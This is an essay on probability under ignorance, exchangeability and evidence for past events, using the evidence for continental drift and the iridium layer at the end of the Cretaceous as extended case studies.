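Norton borrows an example from Glenn Shafer in which we have no idea whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If we give life a low probability, we must give its absence a high one, because the two have to add up to 1, and we have no evidence for that either. Giving 50% to each looks neutral until we distinguish microbes from larger organisms. If we then give equal probabilities to "only microbes", "larger organisms" and "nothing alive", the probability of life becomes 2/3. Norton argues that a low probability expresses disbelief, which leaves no number to express having no idea. In complete ignorance, he would give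 the same value, "ignorance", to every claim that could be either true or false. "Only microbes", "larger organisms" and "one or the other" would then all have the same value. Probabilities above zero can't work this way, because the probability of "one or the other" has to be the sum of the other two.

Ignoring this can lead to surprising conclusions. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there is only one way for nothing to exist and infinitely many ways for something to exist, so the probability that something exists is 1. Norton objects that van Inwagen reaches certainty just by listing possibilities we know nothing about.

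Objective Bayesians reply that assigning equal probabilities is a way to manage ignorance and doesn't express hidden knowledge. Someone who gave 70% to one of two possibilities would be acting as if they had evidence for it. Jaynes also argued against the idea that some kinds of uncertainty can't be captured by a single number. He said mineralogists classify rocks by several properties and can still find a way to trade them off on one scale. Other Bayesians represent ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

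The reply is reasonable as a policy for people who have to act, but it doesn't answer the point about microbes, because the numbers still depend on how someone lists the possibilities. A better reply is that complete ignorance is rare. Everyone who has thought about the history of the continents has known something about rocks and coastlines. Strong evidence also makes the starting point matter less. The two geologists in the tsunami example ended at 91% and 8%, but with a likelihood ratio of a million instead of 90, both would have reached at least 99.9%. So Norton's objection applies mainly to precise priors, and to precise posteriors when the evidence is weak.

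### Chances and the past

In 1957 Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a whole experimental set-up. He wanted to make sense of the statement that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. At first he meant the tendency of a repeatable experiment to produce a certain frequency in the long run, which is close to von Mises's view. He later extended the idea to situations that occur only once. On a single-case view, a fair die has a weak tendency to land on three, and 1/6 measures its strength. That number is right if the tendency has that strength, whatever anyone believes. Critics object that "propensity" is just a new name for what needed explaining, and that no one can test a claim about a single case.

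Propensities are also a poor fit for inferences about the past. Paul Humphreys observed that a sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but it makes no sense to say that a positive result has a propensity to have come from a sick patient, because the patient was already sick or well before the test. Yet the ordinary rules of probability let us reverse any conditional probability, so they provide a probability of sickness given a positive result. This is known as Humphreys' paradox, and some philosophers have responded by devising different rules for propensities. In the tsunami example, the 0.9 could perhaps be a propensity, because tsunamis tend to leave sand behind, but the 91% can't be one, because a layer of sand has no tendency to have been caused by a tsunami.

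Chances can still tell people what to believe. David Lewis's argument about past chances relied on a link between chance and credence that he called the Principal Principle. It can be written

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x,

where ch(A) is the chance of A and C is a rational person's credence before they have any evidence that overrides the chance.

This is fully satisfactory for a radium atom. Its chance of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year follows from a law that covers every radium atom. Someone who gives a particular atom a probability of 0.3 is mistaken, even if the atom then decays. Physicists learned the law by observing many atoms, but they can apply it to one that nobody has observed before.

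The principle is of little use for the opening of the Atlantic, because no known law gives the chance that two continents on a planet like the Earth will be joined and then separate. Even if one did, the rocks and fossils would override that chance, because they are evidence of what happened. Chances can help with parts of the inference, as when geologists date a rock from known rates of radioactive decay. Some future events may lack chances too. Norton describes idealised physical systems whose laws allow several futures without giving any of them a probability.

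### When the order does not matter

Anyone who denies that probability is frequency must explain why people rely on frequencies so much. This problem was especially pressing for de Finetti, who held that all probabilities are credences. Ramsey could accept that a uranium atom's probability of decaying was objective and distinct from credence, but de Finetti had to explain even this probability in terms of what people believe.

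His explanation, in *La prévision* (1937), uses the idea of exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of outcomes are exchangeable if changing the order of the outcomes never changes the probability. Heads-heads-tails, for example, must be exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. The person needn't believe that the coin has a chance of landing heads. De Finetti proved that if the series can go on forever, the probability of any particular run of n outcomes containing s successes must have the form

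P = ∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p).

The expression pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of that run if each trial independently has probability p of success, and μ describes how the person spreads their credence over the possible values of p. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes such beliefs as "mixtures of independent coin tossing experiments". Anyone who thinks the order is irrelevant will therefore reason exactly as if they were trying to discover the coin's fixed but unknown probability of landing heads.

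The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that this holds for infinite series but not for all finite ones. If someone draws both balls from a bag containing one black and one white, the two orders are equally probable. No mixture of coins behaves like this, because any coin that can produce one head and one tail can also produce two heads.

The formula is easiest to use when the person starts by spreading their credence evenly over all values of p. The integral then equals s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. To find the probability that the next trial is a success, we divide the value for s + 1 successes in n + 1 trials by the value for s successes in n trials, which leaves

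(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace used this rule for cases in which every trial so far had been a success. After one success it gives 2/3, as Carnap's method did for the drill cores. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it gives 8/12, or 67%, and after 700 heads in 1,000 it gives almost exactly 70%. Someone else might start out much more confident that the coin is fair, as if they had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Their probability of heads on the next toss would be 52% after the 10 tosses and 68% after the 1,000.

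So frequencies can guide credence even if they aren't what probability is. Both people move towards the observed frequency because they treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant, but each had a credence about the next toss all along. In a 1974 preface, partly reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti called the theorem a bridge between his approach and the older one. Appleby argues that frequentists also need probabilities for single tosses. When they expect a coin to go on behaving as it has so far, they assume that its probability of heads stays the same from toss to toss, which requires each toss to have a probability.

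People still have to judge whether the order matters. If someone writes down "day, night, day, night" for a week, the rule gives "day" a probability of 1/2 of being the next entry, but anyone who looks at the order can predict the next entry more accurately.

A one-off event has no series of this kind. With s and n both at 0, the rule gives 1/2, as the principle of indifference does, whether the question is about the Atlantic or life near Sirius. Geologists have matching coastlines, fossils of the same species on both sides of an ocean, and many other observations of different kinds. These aren't interchangeable as tosses are, so there would be little point in counting them. Bayes' rule still applies, but a geologist has to judge how probable each observation would be if the continents had once been joined, and how probable if they hadn't.

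## What evidence established that the continents moved?

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had the idea in 1910 when he noticed on a world map how well the two sides of the Atlantic would fit together. Others had noticed this before him, and some had guessed that the continents had torn apart. But according to the geologist Martin (1970), Wegener was the first to realise that one or two arguments could neither prove nor refute such an idea. So he gathered observations from geology, geophysics, climatology and the geography of plants and animals. He presented the theory in 1912, published it as a book in 1915 and kept revising the book until 1929.

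### Wegener's case

The fit of the coastlines was the first evidence, but Wegener relied more on fossils and mountain belts. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a reptile about a metre long that was not suited to crossing an ocean, are found only in southern Africa and eastern South America. Fossils of a seed plant called *Glossopteris* are found in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica. A belt of folded mountains reaches the sea near Cape Town, and a similar belt of similar age begins across the Atlantic, south of Buenos Aires. Wegener compared this to a torn newspaper. After matching the edges of the pieces, we can check the fit by seeing whether the lines of print run across the tear.

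Traces of ancient ice were perhaps Wegener's best evidence. About 300 million years ago, glaciers left scratched bedrock and beds of boulders in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. Some of these places are now in the tropics, and in some the scratches show that ice moved inland from what is now open sea. At about the same time, lush swamp forests grew in Europe and North America. If the continents had been where they are today, the ice would have had to cover an enormous area on both sides of the equator while much of the north stayed warm. If the southern continents were joined around the South Pole, the traces fit a single ice cap of a reasonable size.

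Wegener reckoned that if one match across the Atlantic made the odds ten to one in favor of his theory that the continents had moved, six independent matches made them a million to one. He acknowledged that people might find this figure exaggerated.

Geologists already had other explanations for the fossils. Many in Europe believed that whole continents had once filled the gaps between today's continents and later sunk. Many in America thought that the continents and oceans had always been roughly where they are now, and that animals had crossed on narrow land bridges like Panama.

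O'Hara (2018) summarises Wegener's good reply to the idea of sunken continents. Continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser rock below, in a balance called isostasy, so they can't sink. And if land and deep ocean had often changed places, geologists should have found deep-sea sediments on the continents, but they hadn't. The reply is weaker against narrow land bridges, which would have left less evidence to find. But a bridge of any width explains only how animals and plants got across, not the ice.

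### Why most geologists said no

The best-known objection was that nothing could have moved the continents. Wegener suggested that tidal forces moved them, along with a slight pull towards the equator caused by the Earth's rotation. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were about a million times too weak to push continents through the solid ocean floor. He was right that the forces were too weak and that continents can't plough through the ocean floor, and nobody now believes that they do.

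Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, in which hot rock deep in the Earth slowly circulates and carries the continents along. But he had no independent evidence for it. As Macmillan's *The Discovery of Plate Tectonics* recounts, Holmes conceded that speculative ideas invented to fit the requirements "can have no scientific value until they acquire support from independent evidence".

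Critics also disputed the observations. The American palaeontologist Charles Schuchert moved plasticine continents around on a globe and reported large gaps where Wegener had claimed a fit. Others thought Wegener had exaggerated how many species the continents shared. Some of his claims were wrong. O'Hara points out that his maps show the North Atlantic still almost closed at the start of the Quaternary, the period of the recent ice ages, which makes that ocean much too young.

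Historians disagree about whether the geologists who doubted drift were reasonable. Naomi Oreskes doubts that the lack of a known mechanism explains much of their resistance, because geologists had accepted the ice ages without knowing what caused them. She argues that drift conflicted with American geologists' ideas about method. They thought a scientist should collect facts and keep several hypotheses open, and they saw Wegener as an advocate for a cause. Henry Frankel, who wrote a four-volume history of the controversy, is more sympathetic to the sceptics. In his account, each side could raise real difficulties for the other's explanations, and most geologists changed their minds quickly once there was a version of drift without such difficulties.

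Frankel seems to me to explain the timing better, and Oreskes the hostility. South African geologists such as Alexander du Toit, who worked on the rocks in question, were much more receptive than Americans who could read the same publications. Fano and Macchia discuss the rejection in terms of robustness, the agreement of independent lines of evidence. Wegener had several such lines, but his opponents could explain most of them away one at a time, and in the 1930s nobody could date the ocean floor. It was reasonable to be unconvinced, but less reasonable to treat the idea as a joke.

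### A computer and a globe

The case for continental drift began to improve in the 1950s, when British geophysicists studied the faint magnetism of old rocks. Many rocks keep the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed, so they show roughly where the magnetic pole was relative to their continent. Rocks of different ages from Europe gave a track of pole positions, and rocks from North America gave a track of much the same shape, some way to the west. The Earth is unlikely to have had two north magnetic poles, and the tracks came together when the continents were repositioned to close the Atlantic, which suggested that the continents had moved apart.

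In 1965 Edward Bullard, J. E. Everett and Alan Smith, at Cambridge, settled the argument over how well the coastlines of South America and Africa fit together. They used Leonhard Euler's theorem that any movement of a rigid piece across the surface of a sphere is equivalent to a single turn about some axis through the centre. A computer therefore had to find only three numbers, two for the position of the axis and one for the angle of the turn. It chose the values that made the gaps and overlaps between the continents as small as possible. The team matched the edges of the continents about 900 metres below the sea instead of the shorelines, because shorelines move whenever the sea level changes.

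The typical misfit around the Atlantic was between 30 and 90 km. Some of the overlaps are expected because features such as the Niger delta have grown since the ocean opened. The team had to rotate Spain separately and leave out Central America. They thought the fit was too good to be chance but said they had no reliable statistical test for this.

So Schuchert's plasticine had been misleading. But the resemblance between the coasts was already well known, and a closer fit was still the same kind of evidence. The observations that changed most geologists' minds came from the ocean floor, which Wegener had known almost nothing about.

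### Magnetic stripes

A chain of undersea mountains runs down the middle of the Atlantic and on through the other oceans. In the early 1960s Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that molten rock rises and hardens along the crest of this chain, forming new ocean floor that then moves away on both sides. This process, called sea-floor spreading, removes Jeffreys's objection because the continents travel with the ocean floor instead of ploughing through it.

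Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out how to test sea-floor spreading in 1963. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper. The test relies on the fact that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that a compass needle that now points north would once have pointed south. When molten rock cools at the ridge, it keeps the direction of the field at that moment. If the sea floor is spreading, half of this new strip then moves off to each side, and the rock that forms at the crest after the next reversal has the opposite magnetism. Over millions of years, this should produce stripes of alternating magnetism parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern mirrored on either side.

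A ship can detect the stripes from the surface. Its magnetometer gives slightly high readings over rock magnetised in the direction of today's field and slightly low readings over rock magnetised in the opposite direction.

The theory also fixes how wide the stripes should be:

distance from the ridge = speed of spreading × time since the rock formed.

Geologists had already used lavas on land to date the recent reversals, the last of which was about 700,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 4.5 cm a year, the edge of the central stripe should be about 31 km from the crest. At 1 cm a year, it should be 7 km away. Every ridge should have the same sequence of stripes, with wider stripes where the floor moves faster. Someone who thought the ocean floor had always been there would have had no reason to expect this pattern.

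In 1965 the research ship *Eltanin* made systematic crossings of the South Pacific between New Zealand and Chile. Pitman and Heirtzler (1966), in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, reported on four magnetic profiles from these voyages. They printed one of them, Eltanin-19, next to a copy with east and west reversed, and the two curves matched down to bumps of less than 50 gammas, about a thousandth of the strength of the Earth's field. The symmetry became less exact only at about 500 km from the ridge. In Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics*, Pitman says that first seeing the profile was "like being struck by lightning".

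Because symmetry alone doesn't show that the stripes record reversals, Pitman and Heirtzler matched the central stripe and its nearest neighbours with the reversals that geologists had dated on land, which went back 3.4 million years. A single spreading speed of 4.5 cm a year on each side fitted them all. They assumed that this speed had never changed and drew in blocks of normally and reversely magnetised rock to match the rest of the profile, which gave them a list of reversals for the last 10 million years.

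Most of that list came from the Eltanin-19 profile, so its agreement with the profile proved very little. The real test was at the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, in a different ocean almost on the other side of the world. The spreading rate there is about 1 cm a year, so Pitman and Heirtzler squeezed the same blocks horizontally by a factor of 4.5 and calculated what a magnetometer should record over the ridge. They called the match with the measured profiles "generally good", especially on the eastern side.

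The researchers had to double the magnetism of the central block to get the right reading in the middle, and they didn't know why. Parts of the other *Eltanin* profiles were distorted, possibly because the ridge bends there and another ridge joins it. The researchers had picked the three Reykjanes profiles for comparison partly for their length and partly because they were farthest from Iceland, where the land might have disturbed the readings. These are sensible reasons, but we should expect a hand-picked profile to look tidier than an average one.

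Surveys of other ridges soon removed most of the doubt. *Marine Magnetic Anomalies, Geomagnetic Field Reversals, and Motions of the Ocean Floor* (Heirtzler, Dickson and colleagues, 1968) summarised surveys showing the same symmetrical sequence in the North Pacific, South Pacific, South Atlantic and Indian oceans. Cores of mud from the Antarctic seabed also contained much the same reversals for the last five million years. The reversals run from top to bottom in a core, because sediment piles up, but sideways from the ridge on the sea floor. It is hard to think of an error that would produce the same pattern in both, and in lavas on land.

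### Ten earthquakes

The stripes record where the sea floor has been, and earthquakes show which way it is moving now. The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson found a place where the theories predicted different directions of movement.

Long cracks called fracture zones cut across the mid-ocean ridges, and on the far side of a crack the ridge often starts again hundreds of kilometres away. Roughly speaking, the ridge in the equatorial Atlantic runs north to south until it meets an east–west fracture zone, then continues further east on the southern side. The obvious explanation, which geologists call a simple offset, is that the ridge was once a single line and the southern part has slid east. If so, the rock south of the crack should still be moving east relative to the rock north of it.

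Wilson suggested in 1965 that the two parts of the ridge had never been in line. Each part makes new sea floor, which moves away from its crest on both sides. Along the crack between the two crests, the rock on the northern side lies east of the northern crest, so it moves east, and the rock on the southern side lies west of the southern crest, so it moves west. The two sides therefore slide past each other in the opposite direction to the one a simple offset requires. Wilson called this kind of crack a transform fault.

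His idea also implies that earthquakes should occur only between the two crests. Beyond them, the floor on both sides of the crack is moving the same way, so there should be little or no slipping.

The seismologist Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, tested both claims. When rock slips along a fault, it pushes on the rock in front of it and pulls on the rock behind. The first ground movement that seismographs record is therefore a push in some directions and a pull in others. With enough stations, a seismologist can map the four quarters of this pattern and work out how the fault slipped. The method had a poor reputation because in many earlier studies 15 to 20% of the readings contradicted the published solution. But the United States had recently set up a worldwide network of more than 125 stations with standardised instruments.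 Using this and other networks, Sykes reduced the share of inconsistent readings to below 1%.

He analysed 17 earthquakes, and these were his results:

| Where the earthquakes happened | Number | How the rock moved |
|---|---|---|
| On fracture zones across the Mid-Atlantic Ridge and East Pacific Rise | 10 | Sideways, in the direction Wilson predicted |
| On the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, away from known fracture zones | 2 | Pulling apart |
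| On extensions of the ridge system, in East Africa and near Siberia | 4 | Pulling apart |
| On the Macquarie Ridge, south of New Zealand | 1 | Mostly pushing together |

All ten earthquakes on fracture zones slipped in the direction Wilson predicted, not the direction expected from simple offset, whatever odds we assign to that result. The six earthquakes where the rock was pulling apart also fit, because the tension was roughly at right angles to the ridge, as it should be if the sea floor is separating there. The Macquarie Ridge is the exception, but Sykes noted that not all geologists regarded it as a mid-ocean ridge, and he thought its geology might have more in common with New Zealand's.

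One of the ten earthquakes, on the Eltanin fracture zone, is weaker evidence than the others. It was small and remote, and the readings did not determine how the fault had slipped. Sykes could infer the direction only by assuming that the rock had moved sideways along the fracture zone. Excluding this earthquake would leave nine out of nine, which would hardly change the conclusion.

Sykes also made all the readings himself, knowing what Wilson had predicted, which could have biased them. But the seismologists William Stauder and G. A. Bollinger had already published solutions for seven of the same earthquakes, and in six cases the angles of their possible faults agreed with Sykes's to within about 15 degrees. Several of their results supported Wilson, yet they had apparently not noticed that their sideways-slipping earthquakes were all on fracture zones, so it is very unlikely that they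 were steering their results towards his theory.

The earthquakes' locations supported the same conclusion. When Sykes recalculated the positions of earthquakes that occurred in the equatorial Atlantic between 1955 and 1965, nearly all of those on each fracture zone lay between the two crests, and the activity stopped abruptly at the crests. This pattern is difficult to explain as a simple offset. Sykes noted that the earthquakes covered only a few years, or at most a few decades. On their own, they could not show that Africa and South America had once been joined.

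### From 3.35 million years to 80 million

To go further back, geologists needed dates for the older stripes. Heirtzler and colleagues had one secure date, a reversal 3.35 million years ago, which gave a spreading speed of 1.9 cm a year on each side in the South Atlantic. They assumed that this speed had stayed the same and used it to calculate the age of each stripe from its distance. This gave them a list of 171 reversals going back nearly 80 million years.

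This extrapolation was bold because it assumed that a speed measured over the first 64 km or so of sea floor held for about 1,500 km. The authors wrote that the possible error "cannot be over emphasized". The dates also depended heavily on the choice of ocean. With the South Pacific profile, one of the oldest stripes would have come out at about 47 million years old, but a sediment layer that ended close to it seemed to be about 70 million years old. They chose the South Atlantic partly because it better matched the few sediment ages they had.

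Three observations didn't fit:

- A boulder from an undersea mountain in the north-east Pacific was 27 million years old, on sea floor that should have been no older than 3.5 million. A glacier or iceberg might have carried it there, and two samples that other researchers drilled from the same mountain were less than 2 million years old.
- A boulder from close to the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge also looked too old. But it came from a fracture zone, where young and old sea floor lie side by side, so nobody could say how old it ought to be.
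- The sediment becomes suddenly thicker on sea floor older than about 10 million years, which led some geologists to think that spreading had stopped for a time. Heirtzler and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule this out, as long as it had stopped everywhere at once.

The answers to the first two are plausible but a little convenient. Drilling through the sediment to find the age of the sea floor would show whether the time scale was right.

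### Drilling in the South Atlantic

Between December 1968 and January 1969, the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* sailed from Dakar to Rio de Janeiro and drilled a line of holes across the Mid-Atlantic Ridge at about 30 degrees south. Scientists had chosen the sites by their magnetic stripes. At each site, the ship drilled through the sediment to basalt, the volcanic rock of the ocean floor. Sediment starts to collect soon after the floor forms, so the fossils of tiny sea creatures in the lowest sediment should be close in age to the floor.

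SERC, a website for geology teachers, gives the distances and fossil ages from the drilling reports for six sites west of the ridge. The third column below is calculated by dividing each distance by the 1.9 cm a year that Heirtzler and colleagues had used.

| Site | Distance from the ridge (km) | Age calculated at 1.9 cm a year (million years) | Age of the fossils (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
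| 16 | 221 | 12 | 11 |
| 15 | 422 | 22 | 24 |
| 14 | 745 | 39 | 38 |
| 19 | 1,010 | 53 | 49 |
| 20 | 1,303 | 69 | 67 |
| 21 | 1,686 | 89 | 76 |

For the first five sites, the two ages differ by at most about four million years. The difference at site 21 is much larger, but this hole was on the Rio Grande Rise, a separate plateau, and it ended in limestone without reaching basalt, so its fossils give only a minimum age for the floor. The site is also so far out that the calculation goes beyond the end of the 1968 time scale.

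Two more holes, east of the ridge, fitted the same speed. The Deep Sea Drilling Project's *New Evidence of sea-floor spreading in the South Atlantic* (1969), which includes a statement by the chief scientists, Arthur Maxwell and Richard Von Herzen, described a nearly constant spreading rate of about 2 cm a year on each side for 70 million years. Maxwell and Von Herzen mentioned "some discrepancy" between the ages from the fossils and those from the stripes, and expected small corrections to one or the other to remove it.

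Nobody had tuned the 1968 time scale to these fossils, because nobody had drilled them yet, though how much that should count is a separate question. The fossil ages also don't depend on magnetism, so a mistake about the Earth's magnetic field could have spoiled the time scale but couldn't explain why the fossils get steadily older with distance from the ridge.

The drilling also dealt with an old objection. Some geologists had argued that if the sea floor were spreading, the sediment should be much thicker on the older parts, but seismic surveys had found a fairly even layer across the ridge. The cores confirmed that the layer was fairly even, between 70 and 175 metres thick, although the floor under it ranged from 11 to 67 million years old. After seeing the cores, Maxwell and Von Herzen worked out that most of the sediment collects while the floor is young and close to the ridge, and that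 it builds up much more slowly afterwards. Because this explanation came after the evidence, it doesn't count as a successful prediction, but the ages in the cores do support it.

A more serious worry was that the basalt might not be the real bottom. At some sites it had forced its way into existing sediment, so there could be older sediment underneath. Maxwell and Von Herzen doubted that there was much, mainly because the ages increased so evenly. I think this is a fair argument, though it sounds circular. If the drill had stopped short of the true bottom by different amounts at different sites, the ages would have been scattered, which would be more likely to hide a straight line than to create one.

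Penn State's *South Atlantic Ocean and the Theory of Plate Tectonics* reproduces a later summary of the voyage that describes the evidence for sea-floor spreading as "almost unassailable".

The evidence was directly about the sea floor, and concluding that the continents moved takes one more step. If new floor keeps forming in the middle of the Atlantic, either old floor disappears somewhere or the two sides move apart. Around the Pacific, old floor sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. The Atlantic has hardly any trenches, and none along the coasts of Brazil or western Africa, so the continents there must move with the floor. A few geologists thought the whole Earth was expanding instead, but they too believed the continents had separated.

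The date of the separation was less certain. The deepest fossils on the ridge were 67 million years old, and the project's estimate that Africa and South America were joined about 150 million years ago came from extrapolating the motion back in time. The ocean at that latitude is roughly 6,000 km wide, which would take 150 million years to open at 4 cm a year, counting both sides. Geologists now usually put the start of the opening between 130 and 140 million years ago.

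### Measuring the motion directly

Wegener had hoped to prove his theory by measuring a continent's movement directly. Expeditions had measured the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907, and each time it seemed to be further from Europe. The later two measurements implied a speed of about 32 metres a year. This figure resulted from errors in the longitudes, and it made the theory look less plausible because moving a continent that fast would require even stronger forces.

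Surveyors can now measure the continents' movement directly, as Wegener wanted to. They fix receivers to solid rock on each continent and use GPS signals to find their positions each day. A single position can be wrong by several millimetres, but a station that moves 2 cm a year travels 20 cm in ten years, so the motion is easy to see. North America and Europe are moving apart at about 2 cm a year, and Africa and South America at about 3 cm a year.

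The figure for the South Atlantic is lower than the average of nearly 4 cm a year that the drilling gave for the last 70 million years. The ocean is opening more slowly than it used to, so the constant speed that Heirtzler and colleagues assumed was only an approximation.

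## How can a single past event leave decisive evidence?

Scientists can measure the Atlantic widening today with satellite receivers, but they cannot repeat the ocean's opening to see how it happened. Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote of all hypotheses about the remote past that "they can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". The philosopher Carol Cleland disagrees. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), she argues that people who study the past use a method that is different from that of experimenters but no worse.

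Experimenters usually test a general claim, such as that copper expands when heated. They heat copper repeatedly while varying the other conditions, then leave out the heat to see whether it still expands. Geologists and palaeontologists more often start with puzzling traces and think of several events that could have caused them. They then look for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace or group of traces that one explanation clearly accounts for better than the others. She identifies the magnetic stripes as the smoking gun for continental drift.

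A smoking gun only favours one explanation over the others that people have thought of, so a new discovery or hypothesis can overturn that conclusion. It also works only alongside the rest of the evidence. Magnetic stripes would have meant little to someone who knew nothing about reversals or mid-ocean ridges.

One example is a basalt ridge in Connecticut, 25 to 30 metres wide and many miles long, which formed about 200 million years ago when the supercontinent that included Africa and the Americas was breaking up. The magma could have risen straight up through long cracks or flowed in sideways, and either would leave a ridge of this shape. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, describes how the geologists Philpotts and Asher worked out what had happened from the way large crystals had rotated in the moving magma. In the stretch they studied, the magma had spread outwards from a finger-like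 plume, and some of it had then flowed back. Neither explanation was quite right, but the sideways one was closer.

### Broken windows and perfect crimes

There is reason to expect a smoking gun because an event usually leaves so many effects that many separate small groups of them would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that it occurred. David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. If a baseball breaks a bedroom window, for example, someone could take away the ball and sweep up most of the glass, and a few scattered splinters would still be enough to show what happened.

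An event's causes are rarely as redundant as its traces. A short circuit burns a house down only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out, so someone who knows only about the short circuit can't tell whether the house will burn down. For the same reason, it is much easier to prevent a crime than to hide one. Not firing the gun is enough to prevent a shooting, but a murderer who wants to hide one has to remove every footprint and fingerprint separately. Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, adds that volcanologists are confident that a huge eruption happened at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, yet find it very hard to predict the next eruption of Vesuvius.

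Physicists disagree about where the asymmetry ultimately comes from, but examples are common. Broken windows don't reassemble themselves, and ripples in a pond spread out from a dropped stone rather than closing in on it.

In Lewis's strong version, a few traces can guarantee that the event happened. Cleland also allows a weaker version, in which the traces only make the event highly probable. The weaker version is easier to believe, because a few splinters on the floor could have come from a picture frame.

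### The iridium layer

The dinosaurs, apart from birds, died out in a mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Before 1980 palaeontologists had many explanations, including disease, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby supernova and a meteorite. None had strong support, and many palaeontologists suspected that they would never know the cause.

The physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, were trying to work out how long a thin layer of clay from the end of the Cretaceous had taken to form when they found that it contained far more iridium than they expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core when the planet formed. *Extraterrestrial cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary extinction* (Alvarez et al., 1980) reported iridium at about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand, all at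 exactly the time of the extinctions. The paper proposed that a body from space had struck the Earth 65 million years ago, a date that geologists later revised to 66 million (Astronomy, *June 6, 1980*, 2025).

There were two serious explanations for the iridium. Many meteorites are rich in it, but volcanoes can also bring it up from deep in the Earth, and India has vast lava flows of about the right age. In 1984 another team found that the clay contained shocked quartz, grains with crossing sets of parallel fractures. Fracturing quartz this way takes enormous pressure, and geologists knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Fieldwork at volcanoes turned up no matching grains. According to Cleland, the iridium and the quartz together convinced most geologists that a huge meteorite had struck. In 1991 researchers identified a crater of the right age,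 nearly 200 km across, at Chicxulub on the coast of Mexico.

Palaeontologists were slower to accept that the impact had caused the extinction. Their fossil dates couldn't distinguish deaths within a few years from deaths spread over 10,000 years or more. Peter Ward studied ammonites, extinct relatives of the squid, on the Spanish coast and found none within 10 metres of the clay, which suggested that they had died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. A little further up the coast in France, he found plenty within a metre of the clay. Plant fossils also pointed to a sudden disaster. The pollen of flowering plants continues right up to the clay, and above it there are mostly fern spores. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated ground, as botanists saw after Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980.

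The impact is more certain than its role in the extinction. An international review in 2010 concluded that the impact was still the best explanation for the extinction, but some geologists attribute much of the extinction to the Indian eruptions.

The disease hypothesis went out of favour without anyone refuting it. The iridium doesn't rule out disease, but once there was good evidence for an event violent enough to kill the dinosaurs, there was little reason to suppose there had been an epidemic as well.

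### Two lamps going out

The iridium and the quartz are much more convincing together than either would be alone. Cleland explains this with a principle from Hans Reichenbach: when things occur together and would be very unlikely to do so by chance, the best explanation is usually a common cause.

Reichenbach gave the example of two lamps in a room that go out at the same moment. Suppose each bulb burns out on one evening in 1,000, and their shared fuse also blows on one evening in 1,000. If the bulbs fail independently, both will burn out on the same evening only once in a million evenings. So if both lamps go out one evening, a blown fuse is about 1,000 times more probable than two burned-out bulbs.

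Without an impact, one process would have had to supply the iridium and another to fracture the quartz. Both would have had to happen at the same time and leave their products in the same thin layer around the world.

The argument works only if the traces would have been independent without the proposed event. If volcanoes produced both iridium and shocked quartz, volcanism would also explain finding them together. Some correlations have no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries, for unrelated reasons. Slow trends like these can easily coincide, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for a sudden change in one thin layer worldwide.

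A meteorite from Mars shows how much weaker a case is without a second trace. It contains tiny, very pure crystals of magnetite, an iron mineral, that look just like crystals some bacteria make. The researchers who studied the crystals called them a smoking gun for life on Mars, because no known lifeless process produced such crystals. Cleland reports that most scientists remained unconvinced, partly because years of intensive study had found nothing else in the rock that was equally hard to explain without life. Their caution was justified, because a lifeless process that makes such crystals may exist but not have been found yet.

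### Lost traces, patterns and models

In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), the philosopher Derek Turner objects that Cleland's optimism about how much we can learn about the past doesn't follow from the asymmetry. He argues that the present can contain enough traces to settle a question even though researchers can't settle it. Lewis claimed only that the traces exist, and they may be too small or too scattered for anyone to find and read. Natural processes also destroy traces, as when rain wears away footprints or heat and pressure transform rocks. Sometimes the remaining traces fit two histories equally well, and there is good reason to think the others are gone.

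In 2005, the colour of dinosaurs seemed impossible to determine, because everything known about fossils suggested that the pigments had disappeared. Five years later, researchers reported fossil melanosomes, tiny structures that hold pigment, in the feathers of a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx*. The shape of a melanosome depends on its colour, so they could tell that the animal had dark stripes on its tail.

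The example failed, but Turner's general point holds, because people can always ask for more detail than the traces provide. Splinters may show that a window broke and a ball may show what broke it, but without fingerprints there may be no evidence of who threw the ball. Likewise, the evidence that Africa and South America were once joined can be overwhelming without establishing exactly when each stretch of coast separated.

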